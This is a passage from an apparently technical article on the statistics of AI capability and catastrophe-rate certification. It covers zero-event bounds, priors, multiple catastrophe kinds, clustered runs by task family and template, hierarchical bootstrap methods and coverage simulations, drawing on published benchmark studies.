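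A rough calculation for the running example fits that figure. To distinguish a catastrophe rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% with 80% power, the usual approximation gives an average of about 12,400 runs for a system at the lower rate, 36% fewer than the 19,400 of the fixed test. Some tests will take longer than average, so the budget has to allow for that.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more pessimistic about evaluations. It argues that they establish only lower bounds on capability, because one success proves that the system can do a task, while repeated failures may mean only that nobody found the right prompt or gave the system the right tools. The paper accepts statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set as the test tasks, but objects that real tasks don't come from that set and that real users may get much more out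 of the system than the testers did.

The two papers are compatible because they address different problems. The hypothesis test uses the attempts made to draw conclusions about all the attempts that might have been made in the same way. It doesn't cover attempts made in a better way, since a cleverer prompt in effect creates a new success rate that nobody has sampled. The data can support the claim "We are 95% confident that this system, with these tools and prompts, succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts." More runs of the same kind can't establish the much stronger claim that the system can't do the task at all.

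### Starting from a prior

To say how probable it is that this particular system is safe, evaluators need a prior distribution, in this case over catastrophe rates.

The obvious candidate is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the updated distribution is Beta$(1, n+1)$, and the rate has a 95% probability of being below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)} \approx \frac{3}{n+1}.$$

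The prior has the same effect as adding one run without a catastrophe. It lowers the example system's bound from 0.1497% to 0.1496%, and the probability that the system's rate is below the 0.1% threshold is 86.5%. Because the two bounds are so close, people may wrongly conclude that the choice of prior hardly matters.

The choice of prior matters a lot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians routinely call noninformative. One is the Jeffreys prior, Beta$(0.5, 0.5)$, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and near 100%. A test with no catastrophes rules out the high rates and leaves the extra weight near zero. For the 2,000 example runs, the 95% upper bound under the Jeffreys prior is 0.096%, which is below the threshold. The same clean record therefore fails with one standard prior and passes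 with another, and more extreme priors of the same family can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

None of these priors resembles what a sensible person would believe. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the system causes a catastrophe in more than half its runs, and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the threshold. Particle physicists often use a uniform prior for event counts, but the Particle Data Group says this prior doesn't represent a reasonable degree of belief and values it for the behaviour of the limits it produces.

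Winkler and colleagues want analysts to include what they already know. They revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might expect about the same rate from the new one, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%. Combining that expectation with the trial result gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%, a bound about 16 times lower than the one from the rule of three.

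They also dispute that an upper bound is always the cautious choice. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening programme. The rule of three's upper bound overstated the test's false-positive rate, which made the disorder seem less likely than it was. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder using that bound, and 5.3% using the average rate from their own prior.

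It would also be a mistake to reject a new system just because the upper bound on its catastrophe rate exceeds the well-measured rate of the system it replaces. The bound may be high only because the new system has had less testing. Comparing the two systems requires an estimate of each one's catastrophe rate, with its uncertainty.

For certification, though, the dependence on the prior is a serious drawback. In the contrast-agent example, most of the reassurance came from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old. A developer could make the same argument about a new AI model and its predecessor, and critics would have no reason to accept it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from work on safety-critical software, is meant to avoid this problem by assuming as little as possible about the prior. The rule in this example keeps the bound that needs no prior.

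### Many kinds of catastrophe

So far we have treated catastrophes as a single category, but the written definition would list several kinds, perhaps 20, from destroyed records to leaked medical data. Does each kind need its own test?

If no catastrophe of any kind occurs, the evaluators can count all kinds together. After 2,995 clean runs, the rate of *any* catastrophe is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. No single kind can be more common than the total, so the same bound applies to each. It also covers kinds that nobody thought to list, as long as the definition of catastrophe is broad enough for a scorer to recognise them.

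Adding separate bounds gives a much looser bound on the total. In the running example, each of the 20 kinds has an upper bound of 0.15%, so the sum is 3%, whereas the pooled count gives 0.15% for all of them together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

Pooling helps less when one kind of catastrophe does occur. Suppose the system leaks data ten times in 2,995 runs and causes no other catastrophe. The pooled upper bound is now about 0.57%, and the evaluators may want to report that each of the 19 other kinds is rarer than one in 1,000. Applying the rule of three to each of these kinds separately would be a mistake. If all 20 kinds had a true rate of exactly 0.1% and occurred independently, each would have a 5% chance of never occurring during the test. The chance that at least one never occurred,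 and that the evaluators wrongly declared it rarer than one in 1,000, would be 64%.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem in general. Their examples are species that ecologists haven't yet found at a site and mutations that haven't yet turned up in a set of tumours. The quantity they bound is the highest rate among all the kinds not yet seen. The simplest valid method splits the permitted error equally among the $M$ possible kinds, known as a Bonferroni correction, and replaces the rule of three with

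$$U = \frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With 20 kinds, the 3 becomes 6.0, so the evaluators need about 6,000 runs to show that every unseen kind is rarer than one in 1,000. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of kinds, so a hundred kinds would take about 7,600 runs and a thousand about 9,900. A certifier who isn't sure how many kinds to count can therefore use a high estimate without needing proportionally more runs.

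Colombi and colleagues point out that correcting only for the 19 kinds that didn't occur breaks the guarantee, because it uses the same data to choose the kinds and to compute their bounds. They offer tighter methods that use the counts of the kinds that occurred, but there isn't much left to gain. They prove that no method valid in all cases can give bounds that shrink faster than $\ln(K/\alpha)/n$, where $K$ is the number of unseen kinds.

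A list with no limit on the number of possible kinds is harder still. No formula that depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level can work, because there could always be enough moderately rare kinds that one of them goes unobserved. Colombi and colleagues get a bound by assuming that the average number of kinds per run is finite and estimating that average from the data. The pooled bound avoids the problem because it also depends on what occurred, and is small only when few catastrophes of any kind did.

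Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use the Bonferroni correction, and a less strict one due to Simes, for evaluators who test several dangerous capabilities at once. Whether a certifier needs either correction depends on the claim. If evaluators withhold the certificate unless every kind of catastrophe clears its own threshold, they need no correction, for the same reason as in the two-part rule. But 20 kinds with rates just below 0.1% each could add up to a total rate of nearly 2%. A certifier who cares about the total should set a threshold for it and use the pooled bound, which supports a stronger claim and requires less testing.

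### What one in 1,000 means in use

A certified catastrophe rate of one in 1,000 is a ceiling of 1,000 catastrophes per million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. With a uniform prior, for example, the average rate after 2,995 runs without a catastrophe is about 330 per million.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate after $n$ clean runs is $3/n$, so the data are compatible with an average of three catastrophes in the next $n$ runs. A clean test therefore offers real reassurance only about a period of use with far fewer than $n$ runs, and a popular AI system could complete 2,995 tasks in minutes.

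To show with 95% confidence that a system causes at most one catastrophe per million uses, evaluators would need about three million runs without a catastrophe. A system with exactly that rate would still have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in its next million uses. To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, they would need about 58 million such runs, because the rate would have to be below about one in 19.5 million.

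## How resampling task families and templates changes the bounds

The example system's capability lower bound of about 83.7% and catastrophe upper bound of 0.15% are both calculated as if the 2,000 runs were independent. But the runs came from only 200 templates in 20 task families. If runs from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than 2,000 independent runs would, and both bounds are too favourable to the system.

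### Why runs from one template resemble each other

All ten instances of a template share its difficulties, such as an obscure rule or a misleading instruction.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case. The benchmark has 44 office tasks in simulated email, calendar and document services, each run five times under each of 33 combinations of model and software. One task asks the agent to rebalance an on-call rota, which involves reading a schedule, checking who is on leave and following a discussion about swaps. No model completed it under any combination. Those roughly 165 failures are strong evidence about this task, but they provide little more evidence about a different task than a single failure would.

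Difficulty doesn't explain all of the resemblance between a system's repeated results on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from METR, a research non-profit that rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model predicts a task's difficulty from the time people need for it, then adds one adjustment shared by the whole family and another for the task itself. It also allows repeated runs of one system on one task to be correlated after these adjustments, because a system can be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty would predict.

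### Splitting the variance

Suppose the system's true success rate varies between families with standard deviation $\sigma_F$, and between templates of the same family with standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The residual variance $\sigma_R^2$ is what remains within a template, where one instance succeeds and another fails. If the test has $n_F$ families, $n_T$ templates in total and $n$ runs in total, spread evenly, the variance of the overall score is

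$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n_F} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}.$$

Each source of variation shrinks only as the number of independent draws at its own level increases, so more runs reduce only the third term.

For the running example, assume standard deviations of 10 percentage points between families and 15 between templates. A pass-or-fail outcome with an 85% success rate has a total variance of $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. Subtracting $0.10^2$ for families and $0.15^2$ for templates leaves a residual variance of 0.095, so

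$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{0.01}{20} + \frac{0.0225}{200} + \frac{0.095}{2000} = 0.00066.$$

The square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 if the runs were independent. The lower bound falls from 83.7% to $85 - 1.645 \times 2.57$, or 80.8%, which is below the 81% threshold, so the system now fails the capability half of the rule as well.

Families account for 76% of the variance of the score because there are only 20 of them to average over, even though templates differ from each other more than families do. Extra instances reduce only the residual term, which accounts for 7% of the variance.

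| Design | Total runs | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 2,000 | 0.8 points | 83.7% |
| 20 families, 10 templates each, 10 instances each | 2,000 | 2.6 points | 80.8% |
| The same templates, 100 instances each | 20,000 | 2.5 points | 80.9% |
| 40 families, 10 templates each, 5 instances each | 2,000 | 1.9 points | 81.9% |

Ten times as many instances raises the bound by about a tenth of a point. No number of instances would get it to 81%, and even unlimited new templates in the same 20 families would take it only to 81.3%. Spreading the original 2,000 runs over 40 families gets it to 81.9%. A certifier who wanted to clear the threshold as cheaply as possible could add three more families of 100 runs each, which would do more than 18,000 additional runs of the existing templates. (This assumes that the observed score stays at 85%. Writing a new family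 also costs far more than generating instances, which is presumably why test designers prefer instances.)

Whether an evaluator gains more from new questions or from repeated attempts at the same ones depends on where the variance lies, which an average score doesn't show. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's 2026 paper on statistical models for AI evaluation, gives an example from a benchmark of reasoning tasks. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The table questions varied widely in difficulty, but the models answered each one fairly consistently across attempts. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently. New questions would therefore help relatively more on the table problems, and repeated attempts relatively more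 on the logic problems.

### What 2,000 correlated runs are worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups. In the example it is $(0.01 + 0.0225)/0.1275 = 0.25$ for two runs of the same template, and $0.01/0.1275 = 0.08$ for two runs from the same family but different templates.

With a single level of grouping and $m$ runs in each group, an intraclass correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of the score by

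$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Runs in the example are grouped by template and by family. Each run shares its template with 9 other runs, and its family but not its template with another 90. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.255 + 90 \times 0.078 = 10.4$. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 193, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information.

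A correlation of 0.08 between runs in the same family has a much smaller effect with ten runs per family than with 100, where it contributes most of the design effect. This is because the correlation is multiplied by the number of other runs in the family. Results from large automated tests, which can easily generate many instances per family, can therefore look much more precise than they are.

Published data suggest these values are not exaggerated. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed all three quantities for seven collections of agent runs, treating all attempts at the same task as one group. Five of the collections appear here.

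| Kind of task | Runs | Tasks | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| Simple web pages, small agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |

The code-repair tasks have the second-highest correlation in the table but the lowest design effect, because each task was attempted only two or three times. The terminal sessions have a moderate correlation, but Gan and colleagues note that the 40 attempts at each task are equivalent to only about two independent runs. Results within these groups are more alike than results within the example's templates, because each group repeats one task, whereas a template would supply new instances. But the calculation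 ignores any resemblance between different tasks in the same family, which would lower the effective sample sizes further.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

The variance formula needs $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_T$, which nobody knows in advance. The hierarchical bootstrap avoids estimating them separately. It treats the families, templates and instances in the test as a stand-in for the population they came from, and imitates what would happen if evaluators built the whole test again:

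1. Draw 20 families at random from the 20 tested, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each family drawn, draw ten of its templates with replacement.
3. For each template drawn, draw ten of its instances with replacement. If the system attempted each instance several times, redraw those runs too.
4. Compute the success rate of the redrawn test.
5. Repeat the first four steps 10,000 times and sort the results. The 5th percentile, which is the 500th lowest, is the 95% lower bound.

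On average, a redraw leaves out about seven of the 20 families. If the system does equally well in all of them, this hardly affects the score. If it fails three families completely, some redraws will miss all three and others will include them six times in total, so the scores will spread out. The method therefore distinguishes the two extreme cases in the example, 85% success in every family and total failure in three, without anyone having to specify a statistical model.

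Redrawing at every level slightly overstates the uncertainty. A family's score already differs from its true value because of the particular templates and instances in it, so redrawing the families captures that noise, and redrawing the templates and instances too counts some of it twice. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on diagnostic tests in pigs, describes an alternative called the cluster bootstrap, which redraws only the top-level groups and keeps everything inside them. For the running example, the cluster bootstrap should give a lower bound of about 80.9% and the full hierarchical version about 80.3%, compared with 80.8% from the formula. All three are below the threshold, but in a closer case the result could depend on the method.

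Resampling the top level matters most. If evaluators resampled only the 2,000 individual runs, the bootstrap would give the same 83.7% as the calculation that treats the runs as independent, no matter how many times they repeated it.

Resampling tasks in groups sometimes changes the interval only slightly. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), which tests AI on designing transistors, estimates that hints about position improved results by 4.7 points. A bootstrap that resampled the 128 tasks individually gave an interval from −0.4 to 9.8 points. Resampling 61 groups of tasks that shared a source image or a specification gave an interval from −1.0 to 10.3, only about a tenth wider. Most of those groups were small, and comparing two conditions on the same tasks cancels much of the difficulty that the tasks share.

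### Fixed families or random families

Steps 1 to 3 assume that the certifier wants to generalise at every level. If the claim is only about the 20 families in the test, there is no reason to redraw them. The bootstrap then keeps all 20 every time and redraws templates and instances within each. In the variance formula, the family term disappears:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{0.0225}{200} + \frac{0.095}{2000} = 0.00016.$$

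The standard error is 1.3 points and the lower bound is 82.9%, so the system passes. If the templates are also held fixed, only the residual term remains, and the lower bound rises to 83.9%.

The bound falls as the claim covers more tasks. It is 83.9% for new instances of the same 200 templates, 82.9% for new templates in the 20 listed families, and 80.8% for untested families. The first bound would be enough for a firm whose work consists of those 200 procedures, but certifying AGI requires the bound for untested families.

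*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST paper by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction for individual questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across a wider set of similar questions. According to NIST, the textbook standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it includes chance variation in which questions the designers picked. Some pairs of models in the paper's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether it is better on similar questions in general.

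Published evaluations often hold the top level fixed. D'Oro and colleagues redraw scenarios, configurations and attempts within each of 15 phone apps, but never the apps themselves, because they chose the apps deliberately rather than at random. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning models, keeps the number of tasks in each research category constant in every redraw. These choices are reasonable for comparing agents on a particular benchmark, but the resulting intervals don't cover other apps or new research categories. Readers can't know this unless they are told which levels the bootstrap redrew.

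D'Oro and colleagues' reason for fixing the apps is also a problem for certifying AGI. Test designers pick task families because they are important, familiar or easy to score, and there is no complete list of human work to sample from at random. Resampling the families treats the designers' selection as a random sample. It is still the better choice for a claim of generality, because holding the families fixed would assume that no others exist. But the 80.8% bound is reliable only to the extent that the chosen families resemble the rest, and the bootstrap can't check that.

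The choice also determines whether the system passes in the example, since it passes at 82.9% and fails at 80.8%. An evaluator who makes the choice after seeing the scores can therefore choose the result.

The score also depends on how families are weighted. If families differ in size, averaging over runs gives the largest ones the most weight, while averaging the family scores counts each family equally. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and it got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. The average over all questions is 78%, but the average of the two scores is 65.5%. Which average the certifier should use depends on the operating distribution and can't be determined from a confidence interval around either one.

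### Why the bootstrap fails for catastrophes

The example system caused no catastrophes, so the catastrophe rate is zero in all 10,000 bootstrap redraws of its results. The 95th percentile of those rates, which would serve as the upper bound, is therefore also zero. Because the bootstrap resamples only observed results, it would give the same bound after just five runs without a catastrophe.

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026), an audit of simulated workflows, shows this happening where the true probability was known. The audit tested simple programs on tasks made up of eight operations. In one version, four operations had to come before the other four. One program picked the order at random, which gave it a $4! \times 4!/8!$, or exactly 1 in 70, chance of a valid order. It never succeeded in 256 independent trials, a result that had about a 2.5% chance of happening.

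The bootstrap added to the problem when Anand and colleagues averaged this version with three others. The program always succeeded on one of the four and had no observed success on the other three, so every redraw averaged exactly 25%. The 95% interval therefore ran from 25% to 25%, which excluded the true average of 25.4%. They concluded that neither a zero rate nor a zero-width interval proves that something is impossible, and they added Wilson intervals. For the version with the 1-in-70 chance, the Wilson interval reached 1.48%, just high enough to include the true rate of 1.43%.

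The one-sided exact bound that the rule of three approximates would have missed the true rate, because its upper limit after 256 trials without an event is 1.16%. A 95% bound allows misses like this in up to 5% of samples.

The same experiment also shows how clustering can make the upper bound from a zero count too low. Anand and colleagues repeated each ordering under 24 combinations of other settings that had no effect on whether the ordering was valid. The program therefore failed in 6,144 runs of this version, but they point out that the repetitions don't increase the effective number of trials. Applying the rule of three to all 6,144 runs would give an upper bound of 0.05%, about 1/29 of the true rate.

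### Bounding catastrophes when runs are clustered

For the running example, the number of independent trials depends on what causes catastrophes. Suppose first that it is entirely a matter of the template: on a dangerous template the system causes a catastrophe in every instance, and on the others never. The ten instances of a template then amount to one trial, and the test has 200 trials. The upper bound is

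$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} = 1.5\%.$$

If catastrophes depend entirely on the family, because the system mishandles everything to do with, say, medical records, there are only 20 trials:

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%.$$

These bounds are 10 and 93 times the 0.15% bound for independent runs. A system that causes a catastrophe on every task in one family out of eight could still pass this test, because the 20 sampled families might not include any of that kind.

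In practice, a dangerous template probably causes a catastrophe in only some of its instances. Running ten instances then gives several chances to observe one, so the same test with no catastrophes supports a smaller upper bound on the overall rate. The bound is 0.74% if a dangerous template causes a catastrophe half the time, 0.23% if it does so one time in ten, and 0.16% if it does so one time in a hundred, which is almost the same as for independent runs.

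A test with no catastrophes can't show which of these cases applies, because it provides no data for estimating the correlation between catastrophes. Evaluators can estimate the correlation between successes from the results, but using that figure for catastrophes would be a guess, since ordinary failures may have many small causes while catastrophes share one large cause.

The worst-case figures require no such guess. The 1.5% bound holds if the templates are independent draws, however similar the instances of a template are, and the 13.9% bound holds if the families are independent draws, regardless of any dependence within a family. A certifier can choose between them in advance, using the 1.5% bound for claims about new templates in the listed families and the 13.9% bound for claims about untested families.

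Given the template bound, a better test would use more templates and run each one once. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would then take 2,995 clean templates, which is the same number of runs as if the runs were independent, and the only extra work would be writing the templates. This won't work for the family bound, because nobody is going to write 2,995 task families. Even a suite with METR's 79 families would only bring the upper bound down to 3.7%. A test like this therefore can't show that an AI system causes fewer than one catastrophe in 1,000 runs *on kinds of work that it has never been tested on*, unless the certifier assumes something about how catastrophes in different families are related.

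### Other methods and what they cost

The simplest alternative to the bootstrap for allowing for grouping in the capability score is the cluster-robust standard error. When the families are of equal size, this is the standard deviation of the 20 family scores divided by $\sqrt{20}$. The family scores already reflect the variation between templates and instances, so that variation needs no separate treatment. In the example, the family scores would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, which gives the same standard error of 2.6 points as before.

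That standard deviation is estimated from 20 numbers. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide to these methods, describes taking the multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. For 20 families, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.73 and the lower bound falls to 80.6%. For five families, the multiplier would be 2.13.

A mixed model estimates the family and template effects explicitly. It typically models the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as an overall level plus one adjustment for the family and one for the template. Each adjustment is drawn from a bell curve whose width the software estimates from the data. The model can handle families of unequal size, and it shows how much of the variance comes from families and how much from templates. NIST reports that in data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed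 models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. Fitting can also be laborious, and Nguyen and Fithian had to write their own algorithm for their model of METR's tasks.

The certificate is about the average success rate. For a good system, converting the model's overall log-odds level straight into a percentage overstates that average. For example, a system that succeeds 50% of the time in half the families and 99% in the other half has an average success rate of 74.5%, but the midpoint on the log-odds scale corresponds to 91%.

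Hierarchical Bayesian models add prior distributions for the overall level and for the spread between groups. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published free software for fitting these models to AI evaluations, and recommend it especially when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The models' main advantage is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups. In the running example, a family that scored 60% would get an estimate of about 66%, because part of its shortfall from the overall average is probably bad luck with its ten templates.

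The drawbacks are the extra checking and the need to choose a prior. The software draws thousands of samples from the updated distribution in several parallel chains, and the user has to confirm that the chains agree. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge the objection that priors are subjective and answer that stating them openly lets others criticise them.

In their first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the log-odds scale for the spread between domains. The running example's standard deviation of 10 points between families is roughly 0.8 on that scale, a value with almost no probability under this prior. A certifier who copied the prior would pull the estimated spread towards zero and get an interval that is too narrow. The coding and reasoning scores in the worked example, 47% and 84%, are also much further apart than is likely under the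 prior. Thousands of questions per domain make those two scores precise, but the spread between domains is estimated from only two observations. Luettgau and colleagues do advise simulating from a prior before using it, and that check would expose the problem.

None of these models solves the problem of bounding the catastrophe rate when no catastrophe has been observed. The cluster-robust standard error is then zero, and an ordinary mixed model drives the estimated rate towards zero without limit. A Bayesian model returns a positive upper bound, but the prior determines its size and how strongly catastrophes are assumed to cluster.

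Methods with a strict guarantee also exist for the capability bound, but they are very cautious. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 20 family scores gives a lower bound of 57.6%. Gan and colleagues had the same problem when certifying how many agent runs an automatic judge could grade without human help. Two strict methods, one that kept a single attempt per task and one that applied Hoeffding's inequality to task averages, certified nothing in any of their seven collections. Gan and colleagues chose a bootstrap over tasks, whose guarantee is approximate and must be tested by simulation.

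### When there are few families

All of the usable methods estimate the variation between families from the families in the test, and twenty is a small sample for this. If the family scores are normally distributed with an observed standard deviation of 11.5 points, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 8.7 to 16.8. Plugging the two ends into the formula gives lower bounds of 81.8% and 78.8%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The $t$ multiplier allows for this uncertainty on average, but the basic percentile bootstrap does not.

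Some evaluations have few task families, which limits the number of distinct resamples. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) redraws METR's task families 1,000 times for each AI model, but in the older of two data releases, the number of families per model ranges from five to 49. Five families can be redrawn in only 126 distinct combinations, so most of those 1,000 redraws must be repeats. The guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes a similar limit for the wild bootstrap, a variant that randomly flips the sign of each group's deviations, so five groups allow only 32 possible results. The guide reports that this variant can sometimes work remarkably well with very few groups, but tends to deteriorate as the groups become fewer and less alike.

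*AstronOS* (2026) compares ways for an agent to hand over unfinished work, using ten task instances from two templates with three attempts at each instance. Its own method completed 28 of 30 attempts, and the alternatives completed 14 to 16. The paper computes its intervals by resampling the instances a million times. It states that the intervals describe only this set of tasks and that ten instances don't support an interval for any wider population.

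The hardest problem is a kind of task family that the test doesn't contain. Suppose the system is useless in 5% of all task families. A random selection of 20 families would include none of these 36% of the time. The test would then miss the system's worst failures, so the family scores would look similar, the estimated spread would be small, and the lower bound would be high.

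## Simulations and benchmark data that test the intervals

A coverage simulation tests a method of computing confidence intervals on an invented system whose true success rate the researchers choose. They simulate thousands of evaluations, compute an interval from each and count how often the interval contains the chosen rate. A confidence bound from a real evaluation can't be checked this way because the true rate is unknown.

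A simulation of the running example can set the true success rate at exactly 81%, so that any certificate would be false. Each repetition draws 20 family rates, ten template rates within each family and ten pass-or-fail results for each template, using the spreads already assumed for families and templates. It then computes the lower bound and records whether the bound exceeds 81%. The variance formula already predicts roughly how a bound that treats the 2,000 runs as independent would perform. That bound assumes a standard error of 0.9 points, but the scores' actual standard deviation is 2.6 points, so the bound would exceed 81% in about 29% of evaluations, giving coverage of about 71%.

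The coverage measured in a simulation is an estimate, and it depends on how the researchers build the simulated system. If coverage is near 95%, its margin of error is about three percentage points with 200 simulated evaluations and less than half a point with 10,000.

### Three attempts per configuration

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova used simulations like this to argue against textbook error bars for small AI benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve in the Wald formula.) They found these error bars adequate for thousands of questions but usually far too narrow for small, specialised tests.

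D'Oro and colleagues found an extreme case in DigiWorld, their benchmark of 15 purpose-built Android apps for activities such as banking, email and ordering food. The apps correspond to task families. They contain 387 scenarios, which are templates such as sending a given sum to a given contact. A configuration combines an instance of a scenario with one of about ten sets of user data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. There are over 3.2 million configurations, and a rollout is one attempt at one of them.

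Evaluators of such agents typically make three attempts. Of about 19,500 configurations that leading models had attempted, roughly 68% had an observed success rate of 0% and 32% had a rate of 100%. Three failures don't prove that the true rate is zero, so D'Oro and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior to draw a plausible true rate for each configuration, then simulated new attempts. The Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. Under their assumptions, about 74% of sets of three attempts are all failures or all successes, and the Wald interval for each of those sets has zero width.

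The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95% even with a single attempt, but that figure is an average over many true rates. For a configuration with a true success rate of 6%, the Wilson interval from three attempts contains the true rate only 83% of the time, and whenever it misses, its lower limit is too high. A certifier has one system with one unknown rate, and so can't rely much on good average coverage.

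### Which levels have to be redrawn

A second simulation tested intervals for the whole benchmark score, the average of the 15 app scores. Each simulated evaluation had eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts per configuration, or 9,720 runs. D'Oro and colleagues used the real results to set the standard deviation at 25 points between scenarios in the same app and 5 points between configurations of the same scenario. They also ran simulations with smaller standard deviations (8 and 3 points) and with no differences, using ten scenarios per app.

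| Levels redrawn | Coverage, realistic differences | Coverage, small differences | Coverage, no differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 17% | 60% | 86% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% | not reported | not reported |
| Rollouts and scenarios | not reported | not reported | 100% |
| All three | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage is only 17% because a bootstrap that redraws rollouts misses nearly all of the uncertainty. The 120 scenarios contribute about 2.3 points to the standard error, while the individual rollouts contribute only about 0.4. Even with no differences between scenarios, coverage reaches only 86%, because redrawing three results from the same three gives two-thirds of the variance that new attempts would.

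The rise from 17% to 56% is weaker evidence that configurations matter. D'Oro and colleagues say that each level captures genuine uncertainty, but the configurations in their simulation hardly differ. A spread of 5 points over 3,240 configurations adds less than a tenth of a point to the standard error. Redrawing configurations also redraws the random variation in their rollouts, so most of the rise probably comes from counting that variation several times. The interval widths support this explanation. With no differences at all, redrawing scenarios and rollouts gave an interval 2.4 points wide that always contained the true value, and adding configurations widened it to 6.1 points. For a certifier, the extra width is an error in the safe direction, although it would fail some good systems.

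All these coverage figures are for the average over the same 15 apps, which D'Oro and colleagues treat as fixed. The simulated apps had success rates from 16% to 62%. If they were a random sample of all apps, with rates spread evenly over that range, the choice of apps would add about 3.8 points to the standard error, more than the scenarios do. An interval with 95% coverage for these 15 apps would then contain the average for all apps only about 70% of the time.

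Intervals that are too narrow also lead to bad choices. D'Oro and colleagues imagined a buyer choosing between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for each app. They calculated the expected loss for each app by multiplying the chance of picking the worse model by the performance gap, then added up the losses. On three apps, the buyer would declare a winner using Wald intervals but not using the hierarchical bootstrap. Withholding judgement on those three reduced the total expected loss from 9.8% to 6.0%.

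A confidence interval can be correct even when the score it describes doesn't measure ability. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script that replayed the clicks without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. If the model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and the script's author can record $k$ attempts, the script succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model with a 50% success rate yields a script with an 87.5% success rate after three attempts. On DigiWorld, where the starting state changes, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Repeating OSWorld thousands of times would give a very narrow interval around the script's score, but the score still wouldn't measure ability.

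### A certificate that ignored clustering

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller warned that many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, but the textbook standard error treats those questions as independent. Accounting for the grouping more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks. Cutting the number of independent questions to a ninth would make the interval three times as wide.

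Gan and colleagues studied how this affects a certificate for an automatic judge that rejects low-scoring agent runs without a human check. The certificate gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the share of rejected runs that were actually successes. The naive version applies the exact Clopper–Pearson bound as though all runs were independent. It also tries 40 possible cut-off scores, so it splits the permitted 5% error among them.

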